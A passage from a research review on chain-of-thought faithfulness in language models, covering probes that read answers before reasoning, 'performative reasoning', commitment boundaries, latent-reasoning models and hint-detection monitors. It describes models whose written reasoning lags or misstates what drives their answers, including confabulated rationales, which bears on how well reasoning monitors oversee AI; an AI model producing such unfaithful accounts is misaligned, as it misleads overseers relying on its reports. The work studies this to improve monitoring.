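After the rotation, the models averaged 19 tokens per question, compared with about 200 or more when they reasoned. LLaMA also correctly answered 64% of the questions it had got wrong both with and without reasoning, and Qwen correctly answered 70% of the questions it had got wrong both ways.

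However, the researchers used the correct answer to each question to build that question's direction. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes", an activation can end up in the successful group merely by making "yes" more likely. This resembles the selection problem Shanks found in studies of unaware people, where choosing cases by their results creates part of the effect. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, the gain disappeared. A program they trained to predict the direction from the prompt alone didn't raise accuracy either.

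The rotation doesn't fully remove the report. LLaMA still wrote about 39 tokens of working on each GSM8K problem, down from 179, which suggests that it doesn't need much of the text it normally writes. But even if a copied activation works in a new run, the original run may not have used the same information to reach its answer.

### Models that reason in latent states

A latent-reasoning model has no written reasoning but can still store intermediate results. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes two examples, Coconut and CODI. These models feed an activation back in as the next input instead of first turning it into a word. They do this a fixed number of times and then write the answer. Both learn from written solutions. Coconut's training replaces the written steps with latent ones, one step at a time.

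In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (February 2026) examined whether CODI works through a problem in order. They trained a tiny three-layer version on arithmetic problems with known intermediate results. The procedure is to multiply the first number by the second, add 1, take the remainder after dividing by 50, and repeat with the next number. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 16, the remainder when 66 is divided by 50.

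On problems this short, the intermediate result was decodable at all six latent steps. To test whether the model used it, Liang and Pan changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and then restored single activations from the correct run. This often corrected the answer when the activation was at the start of the latent reasoning or at its first two steps, but never at later steps, although the result was decodable there too. Information about the last input instead went more or less directly to the position where the model wrote its answer.

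In problems with four or more operations, only the last one or two intermediate results were decodable. Liang and Pan attribute this to operations that discard information. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 50 leaves only five possible results, so much of what came before no longer affects the answer. With a prime divisor such as 41, each operation preserves the earlier information. In that case the model's accuracy dropped, and even the last intermediate result was no longer decodable. Latent steps therefore don't guarantee step-by-step reasoning, at least in this very small model.

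*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) applied the hint test to direct-answer, written-reasoning and latent-reasoning versions of a model with 1 billion parameters. On GSM8K without hints, the direct-answer version got 25.5% right, the latent-reasoning version (CODI) 55.5% and the written-reasoning version 61.9%, so latent reasoning recovered most of the accuracy lost without written reasoning. But researchers have to train each version separately, so the versions differ in the model as well as the report.

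The hints in this study were correct answers, and the researchers trained the models further to use them. They then tried to tell, from the hinted run alone, whether the hint had changed the answer. In maths, they could often tell from the written reasoning. The answer contradicted the last line of working in 79% of cases where the hint had changed the answer, and in 4% of other cases. The reasoning helped much less on common-sense questions, where people can argue plausibly for several answers.

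A probe on the activations at the answer was the most consistent detector of the hint's influence across the three kinds of model. That influence was therefore decodable even when the model had written no reasoning, though this doesn't show when the hint took effect. The probe transferred poorly to a second set of common-sense questions, scoring 0.53 for one latent-reasoning model, where 0.5 is chance.

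## Decoding a model's answer before it is written

Editing or removing a chain of thought changes the run that researchers want to understand. They can avoid this by letting the model reason and answer as usual while they save its activations. They then choose a point partway through the reasoning and compare how well the activations so far predict the final answer with how much the text so far reveals about it. If the activations predict the answer many sentences before the text reveals it, the model's report lags behind its internal state.

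The final answer plays the same role as the button presses in the rivalry experiments. Researchers train a probe to predict the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, and then apply the probe to new questions at points before the model has answered. A probe applied before the reasoning can only pick up information available at the start, but *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that one applied at the end may pick up what the model has just written.

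### Three ways to predict the final answer

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) applied this design to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions, which often take several steps to answer.

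At each point in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. An attention probe, described below, predicted it from the activations. Forced answering cut the reasoning off, inserted the beginning of an answer and recorded the probabilities the model then gave to A, B, C and D. A monitor, which was another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), read the reasoning so far and predicted which option the model would choose, or answered "N/A" if the text didn't yet favour one.

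An ordinary linear probe, which classifies one activation at a time, barely beat chance on MMLU-Redux. Averaged over the whole reasoning, it predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with 32% accuracy, compared with about 28% for chance and 88% for the attention probe. Boppana and colleagues attribute the difference to where the answer is encoded. The activation at a comma in the middle of a sentence about option C may not encode the final answer, even if activations at a few earlier tokens do. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each activation and classifies the weighted average of all the activations so far. It can therefore give the comma little weight and rely mostly on the few tokens that encode the answer.

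A probe that draws on every token might work out the answer itself. This is unlikely for the attention probe, because such a small classifier could hardly hold the knowledge needed to answer questions in 57 subjects. The researchers also checked by training the same kind of probe on random labels, and it scored 28%. This is weaker evidence, because no probe could predict random labels on new questions.

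### Performative reasoning on easy and hard questions

On MMLU-Redux, the attention probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor matched them only later. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident that DeepSeek-R1 would choose option B before the model had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were still working out the answer when its activations already indicate its final answer with high confidence.

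On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved more gradually. To put a number on the contrast, the researchers plotted each method's accuracy against the position in the reasoning and fitted a smooth curve. At every 5% of the way through, they took the difference between the slopes of two curves, ignoring its sign, and then averaged these differences:

performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

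Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% over the reasoning, and the monitor's from 5% to 95%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.90, so performativity is 0.75. If both rise by 40 points, performativity is 0, even if the probe stays 30 points ahead throughout. A value near 0 therefore means the activations and the text gain information at about the same rate, and the gap at the start has to be considered separately.

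| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose performativity on the hard questions is still about half that on the easy ones.

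Some of the gap may arise because the researchers told the monitor that answering "N/A" was better than guessing too early, whereas the probe always had to pick an option. In signal detection terms, the monitor had a strict criterion and the probe made a forced choice, so the probe would tend to look better informed even if both had the same evidence. But the monitor had the same instructions for both sets of questions, so they don't easily explain why the gap was so much larger on the easy set.

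Difficulty also depends on the model, since a small model may have to work out an answer that a large one can recall from memory. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The probe's accuracy averaged 55% on the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 73% on one with 32 billion. The smaller models also showed a smaller gap between probe and monitor, especially in the first half of the reasoning.

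### Backtracking and stopping early

Reasoning models often write things like "Wait, let me reconsider". Boppana and colleagues found that such phrases are less common when the activations already indicate the answer, which suggests that they are not only for show. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. About 2.0% of the reasoning steps in these responses contained a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a correction, compared with 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

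The researchers conclude that changes of course mostly reflect real uncertainty, and they write in their summary that these changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. The figures support a weaker claim, since changes of course were still almost half as common when the probe was confident throughout.

Written reconsiderations did not consistently follow large shifts in the probe's confidence. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to write a reconsideration in the 10 steps after a large shift as at other times. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the reconsiderations seemed to come before the shifts. The results also varied with the size of the window and of the shift.

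A practical test is to stop the model once the probe is confident enough and use the probe's answer. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, stopping at 95% confidence kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. So even on questions where the reasoning looked genuine, the model wrote much of the text after the probe could already read the answer.

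### Answers readable before the reasoning begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer at only one token, the last before the model starts to reason. In their prompts this was always the colon after "Let's think step by step". A simple probe is more likely to find the answer there than in the middle of a long text, because the token and its role are the same every time.

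They gave five fairly small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to say whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sports was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The researchers averaged the activations at the colon over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

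w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. The researchers scored each new question by how closely its activation pointed along w. They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

They also tested how much the models depended on their reasoning by replacing it with an ellipsis or with a version that GPT-5 had subtly altered to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models, except for the gain from reasoning, which is an average.

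| Task | Probe AUC | Gain in accuracy from reasoning | Answers changed by ellipsis | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgements | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Gemma 2 2B got 23% of the anachronism questions wrong, but the probe predicted its answers almost perfectly, including the wrong ones, so the probe can't simply be detecting the correct answer. The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, which is what we would expect if the models work out those answers while they write. Sports questions fit this pattern less well, because reasoning helped about as much but the answers were easier to predict in advance.

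To test whether activity along w influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activation at every token the models wrote, steering them towards the answer they hadn't given. This often changed the answer. Pushing equally hard in a random direction at right angles to w changed fewer answers, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models. The random pushes still changed some answers because a model that can no longer reason guesses, and guessing changes a yes-or-no answer half the time.

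Steering also changed the rationales. In one case, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that followed, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. In other cases, the model wrote true premises and ignored them. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. The researchers take such cases as a sign that the answer can bypass the written reasoning.

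Coherent rationales for a wrong answer are good evidence that steering does more than break the model, but they were not the usual result. Another model classified a random sample of 200 steered responses and found that 108 contained both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, 47 were confabulations, and 40 had true premises but an unsupported conclusion. Cox and colleagues also point out that they were still steering when the model wrote its answer, so part of the effect may come from making "yes" or "no" more likely at that point.

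But for GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model they tried, the AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and even there, steering changed hardly any answers. Ye and colleagues found a wider gap in Gemma 2 9B between what a probe could decode and what the model used. On a task with nested brackets, a probe decoded the number of open brackets with 82% accuracy, but the model got none of the problems right.

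### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. They tested GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond.

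The answer seems to appear suddenly. In GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to a set of competition problems, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest, and confidence was mostly near either its starting or its final level. The ratio matters because every series of numbers has a largest increase, so finding one proves little. The answer appeared after only 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma, and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS.

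Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. This is compatible with Boppana and colleagues' results, although the two appear to conflict, because Scalena and colleagues left out every question the model could answer correctly without reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, the omitted questions are probably the ones with the most performative reasoning.

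They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this on GPT-OSS 20B, they changed some of the numbers in its reasoning by up to 5 and forced an answer:

| Numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors before the boundary clearly do more damage. But when half the later numbers were wrong, the answer changed in more than a quarter of runs, so the model was still taking account of what it wrote. The two conditions also weren't quite parallel, because when the researchers changed numbers before the boundary, they deleted everything after it, which left no later steps to correct the errors.

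Phrases such as "wait" and "but" were about equally common on both sides of the boundary, so they are a poor guide to whether a model might still change its answer. Scalena and colleagues got a better guide by training an attention probe to recognise when the model had reached its final answer, and they used it to stop the reasoning early. On the competition problems, one setting cut GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning tokens by 39% and kept 89% of its accuracy, while a more cautious setting cut them by 26% and kept 98%.

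In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for similar text in nine models on seven sets of questions. They used the logit lens, which takes an activation from any layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally produces the scores for the next token. They counted a model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and checked whether that answer had also appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the model kept writing while the internal signal hardly changed. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered it more.

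Their measure tracks the correct answer rather than the one the model eventually gives, so it misses cases where the model commits to a wrong answer. It also counts the answer as disclosed when the text only mentions it as a possibility.

Li and colleagues found that the internal signal and the text agreed least where reasoning improved accuracy most. This is roughly the opposite of what the results from Cox and colleagues and from Boppana and colleagues suggest. But the association was only moderate and depended heavily on one set of planning problems, so it is weak evidence against those results.

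### Answers readable only near the end

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found much less foresight. They trained small networks to predict a model's final answer from single activations throughout its reasoning, on 12 kinds of task. The models were Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model that they had trained on these tasks.

In one task, Parity, the models had to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. They counted through it in writing. When the smaller model had one digit left to count, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of 0.51, which is about chance. After the last digit, this rose to 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94. In another task, the models had to say whether a chain of links connected two points, and the answer became readable only after they had traced a complete path or loop.

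Parity is an extreme case because a partial count gives almost no information about the result. On questions about common sense and general knowledge, Xu and colleagues did find an early signal. But on almost every task, answers read from the first few reasoning tokens were less accurate than those the same model gave when told to answer without reasoning. The researchers conclude that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a plan worked out in advance.

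The probe may also have missed something because it used one activation at a time, as did the linear probe that failed on DeepSeek-R1. An attention probe might have found more. This is unlikely to explain the result for Parity, though. The models did little better than chance on that task when they had to answer directly, so the answer probably didn't exist until the model had finished counting.

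### What an early answer leaves open

A model may still abandon an answer that a probe can read early. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, and the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% as the model went through the choices. At step 38 the model's reasoning mentioned a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Scalena and colleagues found many such provisional guesses before the commitment boundary, with an average probability of 0.69 before the models revised them. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) argues that some early readings may not even be guesses about the answer, since a probe can also pick up an option that the model is about to mention.

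An early reading may also reflect a prior, a leaning the model has before it processes the details. When Cox and colleagues translated their directions into words, they tended to get general concepts such as "impossible" rather than "yes" or "no". If a model represents a sentence as impossible, it will probably answer that the sentence contains an anachronism. The anachronism task had the most predictable answers of the four, yet misleading reasoning overturned more than half of them in every model. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed in advance but "held defeasibly".

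*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found the same with addition. Two versions of the model Olmo 3 7B answered 99% and 98% of 100 sums correctly without reasoning. Dalton then took 10 sums that both versions could do and supplied reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. One version repeated the wrong answer all 10 times and the other 7 times, so the models' ability to produce the right answer at the start did not determine their final answer.

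If a model has settled on an answer, it should keep that answer even when its reasoning counts against it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes cases where a model's reasoning mentions the fact that should decide the question, but the model still gives the answer it started with. Being able to decode an answer early isn't enough to distinguish these cases from the sums, where the wrong reasoning determined the final answer.

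Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can also make an answer seem to vanish. When Dalton stopped the reasoning two-thirds of the way through, the two versions gave the right answer only 17% to 22% of the time, although they had been almost perfect before the reasoning began. They could probably still add, but a half-finished calculation ends in partial results, and a model forced to answer at that point may give one of those. A forced answer is a report the model would not otherwise have made, so it can have its own report confound. *Drop the Act* (2026) adds that forced answering shows when a correct answer can be extracted, but not whether the written reasoning produced it.

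Even if a model has settled on an answer, the text that follows may be a check. Someone who adds up a bill twice usually gets the same total, but the second addition can catch a mistake in the first. Checks that usually confirm the answer would look like epiphenomenal text in most of these experiments, and skipping them would reduce accuracy only slightly on average. Early stopping did reduce accuracy somewhat, which could mean that later text sometimes corrects mistakes, or just that the probe sometimes stopped the model too soon. A better test would be to plant an error before the commitment boundary, let the model carry on, and see how often it corrects the error.

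## Distinguishing a settled answer from the word about to be written

When people press the left button to say that dots are moving, their brain activity reflects both the judgement and the movement of the hand. If "moving" always means the left button, a classifier can't tell the two apart. Sandhaeger, Omejc and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract perceptual choice signals during action-linked decisions in the human brain*, separated them by changing which hand meant "yes" from trial to trial. They recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 33 people judging whether a field of dots contained downward motion. On half the trials, a cue shown before the dots told people which hand to use. On the other half, the cue came after the dots, so people had no particular movement to prepare while they watched.

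The recordings contained information about the judgement in both conditions. A decoder trained on one condition did about as well on the other as would be expected if the brain represented the judgement the same way in both. The pattern for the judgement was nearly unrelated to the pattern for the hand. So the judgement was more than a prepared movement, although everyone knew they would eventually have to report it.

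Language models raise a similar problem. Just before a model writes a word, its activations must contain the information that produces the word. This signal, called imminent emission, is the counterpart of the brain activity that prepares a key press. If the word names one of the options in a question, a probe may detect that option, and researchers may conclude that the model has settled on it, even if the model is about to write that the option is wrong.

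### Two probes at the same position

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, published in November 2026, Han, Kim and Jeon look for places where the next name a model writes differs from its final answer. They use an artificial reasoning task called DecisionDepth, in which a model applies rules to pick the right candidate from a short list. Suppose the right candidate is Heron, and partway through its reasoning the model writes that Falcon breaks a rule. At the token just before "Falcon", a probe for the word about to be written should detect Falcon, while a probe for a settled answer should detect Heron.

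The researchers train two probes of the same kind on activations from this position, one to predict the next name and the other to predict the final answer. Each probe compares the activation with a vector for each candidate and picks the best match. The researchers use only problems that the model gets right. From each problem, they use only the first wrong candidate the model names, and only if the right answer hasn't yet appeared in the reasoning.

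The two probes have different chance levels. If there are K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The next name is always a wrong candidate at these positions, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right one would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. With five candidates, the chance levels are 20% for the final answer and 25% for the next name. The higher figure is a strict standard, since a probe would need some information about the right answer to avoid it. The emission gap compares how far each probe exceeds its own chance level, averaged over problems:

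emission gap = [accuracy for next name − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy for final answer − average of 1/K]

For Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the probes identified the next name 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%) and the final answer 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). They therefore beat chance by 73.2 percentage points for the next name and 3.5 for the final answer, a gap of 69.7 points. The published gap is 69.6, probably because of rounding or because the published results are medians over three rounds of training the probes.

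| Model and task | Next name (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 69.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 57.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 51.1 points |

The logical-deduction result is weaker evidence because the model might already have named the answer in the group of problems used. Only 61 problems met the original conditions, so the researchers followed a rule they had set in advance and used this larger group.

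The last layer of a model has to encode the next token, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the final few layers switch to representing it. Han and colleagues took their main measurements at the last of Qwen3.5-4B's 32 layers, so they repeated them at earlier ones. At layer 16, the probes could read neither the next name nor the final answer. From layer 20 on, they could read the next name more than 90% of the time, while accuracy for the final answer stayed near chance.

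The probe could read the final answer only close to where the model wrote it in its conclusion. Sixteen tokens before the answer, the probe identified it 18.2% of the time, which is about chance. Accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before the answer and 85.7% one token before. This rise alone doesn't show whether the probe detected a settled answer or the word about to be written, because the model had likely settled on its answer by then. But accuracy fell back to 38.9% two tokens after the answer, when the model's answer had presumably not changed, which suggests that the probe was largely detecting the upcoming word.

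The final answer may have been hard to read halfway through the reasoning because Llama-3.1-8B didn't have one yet. The model did no better than chance on DecisionDepth when it had to answer without reasoning. The experiment shows that a probe can detect a candidate very reliably when the model may not have chosen anything, but not that the answer probes in other studies were reading the next word. A more direct test would be to train a probe just before final answers and then apply it just before wrong candidates. If it picked the wrong candidates, it would have been detecting the word about to be written.

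### The opposite result on multiple-choice questions

Han and colleagues found the reverse when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the set of mostly recall questions from which MMLU-Redux comes. This time they let the model reason at length before answering, and they used an attention probe like the one Boppana and colleagues used. They tested the probe on 467 questions, including ones the model got wrong. They now defined the "next name" as the first option letter within the next 64 tokens, and they used every position in the reasoning where this letter differed from the model's final answer.

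The baseline for each probe was to guess the most common letter every time. At layer 22, the probe for the next letter beat its baseline by 23.0 points, and the probe for the final answer beat its own by 62.8 points. This difference of about 40 points was almost the same at layer 31 and appeared in every round of training.

The size of this difference is hard to interpret. A model's final answer stays the same throughout its reasoning, while the next letter keeps changing, so the next letter is harder to predict. Even a predictor that knew the best single letter to guess for each question would get the next letter right only 57.7% of the time. But several checks suggest that the probe really was reading the model's answer:

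- On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it wasn't solving the questions itself.
- Before the model had mentioned any option letter, the probe already beat its baseline by 40.2 points.
- Repeating the last letter mentioned would have beaten the baseline by only 17.5 points, so the probe wasn't merely copying recent text.

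The researchers can't say why the result reversed, because they changed the model, the task, the positions, the type of probe and the prompt all at once. They tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by testing Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both DecisionDepth and MMLU with the same method. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next name didn't train reliably. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 improved even on their own training examples. For Qwen3-8B, one probe at each layer ended up worse than it began, which ruled out any result under the criteria set in advance. A simpler probe had found the next name in Qwen3.5-4B's activations with 96.6% accuracy, so the failure can't mean that the name was missing there.

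On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B gave much the same result as Qwen3-8B, favouring the final answer by 35.6 points at layer 19. This analysis was exploratory, because the researchers wrote its rules after an earlier training check had failed. Still, Qwen3.5-4B gave opposite results on the two tasks, so the choice of model alone is unlikely to explain why the results differ.

Two other explanations seem plausible to me, but they are guesses about the setup, and no one has tested either directly. MMLU questions may let a model recall an answer early, and a letter up to 64 tokens away is hardly about to be written.

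In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict upcoming words in ordinary text and found that accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did about as well as guessing from word frequencies.

### Checking that a probe could have found the answer

When a probe fails to find the final answer, the answer may be absent or the probe may be too weak. Researchers can test the probe by planting a signal of known strength. Han and colleagues added the vector for the right candidate to each activation at three strengths and retrained the probe. For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, the probe identified the answer 97.5% of the time at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at about a thirtieth. Its accuracy without a planted signal was 22.1%, so any natural signal of the same form was probably weaker than the weakest planted one.

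For Llama, the natural signal fell between the two weaker doses. On the logical-deduction problems, the probe missed the planted signal at a tenth of full strength, so its failure to find the model's answer there is weaker evidence that the answer was absent. The larger limitation is that a probe that finds the planted signal could still miss the answer if the model encodes it in a different direction from the one the researchers chose.

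*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the same kind of check on a different measurement, the rate at which a model's loss grows along a given direction. The method returned 4.00 for a planted direction with fourth-power growth and 2.00 for one with quadratic growth. If it finds no fourth-power growth in the model, a fault in the method is therefore a less likely explanation.

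Han and colleagues ran two controls to check their probe's strong result on DecisionDepth. When they shuffled the next names among the training examples, accuracy fell to 14.4%. When they took activations from random positions instead of the token before a name, it fell to 20.4%. Both are below the 23.4% chance level, so the original probe depended on a real link between the activation and the name that followed.

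The shuffling test exposed a problem in another of their experiments, on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Before the model mentioned an option other than its final answer, the probes identified that option 79.4% of the time and the final answer 30.3% of the time, which looked like the DecisionDepth result. But a probe trained on shuffled labels still scored 42.6%, above the 33.3% expected by chance. Models tend to discuss options in order, so a probe can partly predict the next letter without using any information specific to the question. The researchers therefore didn't count this experiment as support.

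### Control tasks and probe capacity

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this using ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat", for example, might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which label goes with which word. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

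selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have got most of its real-task score by memorising. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly changed its accuracy on the real task.

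A control task is a harder test than the random labels Boppana and colleagues used, because its words appear again in the test set, so memorising raises a probe's score. Memorising is also common. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), most of the probes that learned their training examples failed on new ones.

Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted control tasks to written reasoning. They had trained probes to predict whether an activation copied from a reasoning run would lead a model to the correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes they tested did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so they were detecting more than position.

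A high score on a control task may not always count against the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the activations contribute nothing to that score. An activation encodes which word it belongs to, and the easier this is to read, the easier the control task's random labels are to learn. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate but less selective than probes on its second, perhaps because the first layer makes the word's identity easier to read. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly a probe can describe the labels with the help of the activations.

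Han and colleagues tested whether larger probes would do better by training four probes of increasing size on activations from before the reasoning began. Accuracy on the training examples rose from 30.0% to 95.9% as the larger probes memorised more of them, but accuracy on new problems stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, close to the 17.6% expected by chance. They didn't test the positions just before a name, so a larger probe might still find the final answer there.

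Even a selective probe may add nothing to what a reader can see in the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes probes that seemed to detect whether the conclusions models had to write out were correct. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better. With strict marking, these features had an AUC of 0.947 for one model, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which any reader could see.

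### Attempts to change the activations

None of these checks shows that a model uses what a probe reads. Han and colleagues tried to test this by pushing activations towards a different candidate. They first checked the method at the point where the model writes its answer, where a push should change the answer if the method works. The push changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment.

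They then tried a cruder intervention, which they labelled exploratory. They replaced the whole activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model wrote the other name next 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. These results aren't enough to conclude that the name about to be written and the final answer are separate. An activation just before a name has to contain whatever produces that name, so the first result is close to inevitable, and the researchers hadn't decided in advance how small a change in the final answer would count as none.

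Ma and Rui had more success with rhyming couplets. In the three largest models they tested, a probe at the end of the first line could predict the word that would end the second. To test whether the models used this information, they replaced the activation at that position with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. The second line then took the new rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which relied instead on the activation at the rhyming word itself.

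### Which early-decoding claims are at risk

A probe that can read the answer before the reasoning starts is unlikely to be detecting the word about to be written. Cox and colleagues read answers at the colon after "Let's think step by step", where the next word starts an explanation and isn't "yes" or "no". Boppana and colleagues also got early answers without a probe, by forcing the model to respond. In their "New World Order" example, the probe's prediction held steady as the model moved from one option to the next, but it should have changed if the probe had been reading the next option.

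In the middle of the reasoning, a settled answer is harder to tell apart from the word about to be written, especially where the model is weighing options by name. If a probe briefly favours option C there, it may have detected a provisional choice or only that the next letter is "C". Scalena and colleagues trained their probe for the commitment boundary on activations at the last token of each sentence, which may already reflect what the next sentence will say. But their labels came from forcing the model to answer, so the boundary itself doesn't depend on the probe.

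Sudden jumps near the end are the hardest to interpret. When Xu and colleagues had a model count digits, the answer became readable only after the last digit, when the model had little left to write except the answer. The jump could mean that the model had just worked out the answer, that it was about to write it, or both. This ambiguity doesn't affect their finding that the answer was unreadable earlier. To separate the two explanations, the model would have to finish counting and then write about something else before it answers.

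## Holding the text fixed and changing the question

Researchers can separate a model's answer from the word it is about to write by having it work out the answer while writing something unrelated. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on evaluating 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", a readout of the model's middle-layer activations included "nine" and, some layers later, "seven", although the copied sentence gave no sign of the calculation. The readout switched to the end of "crookedly" only in the last few layers.

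In many of the paper's experiments, the researchers keep the text the same and change what the model has to do with it. This helps them separate the information the model uses from the information it can report.

### Global workspace theory

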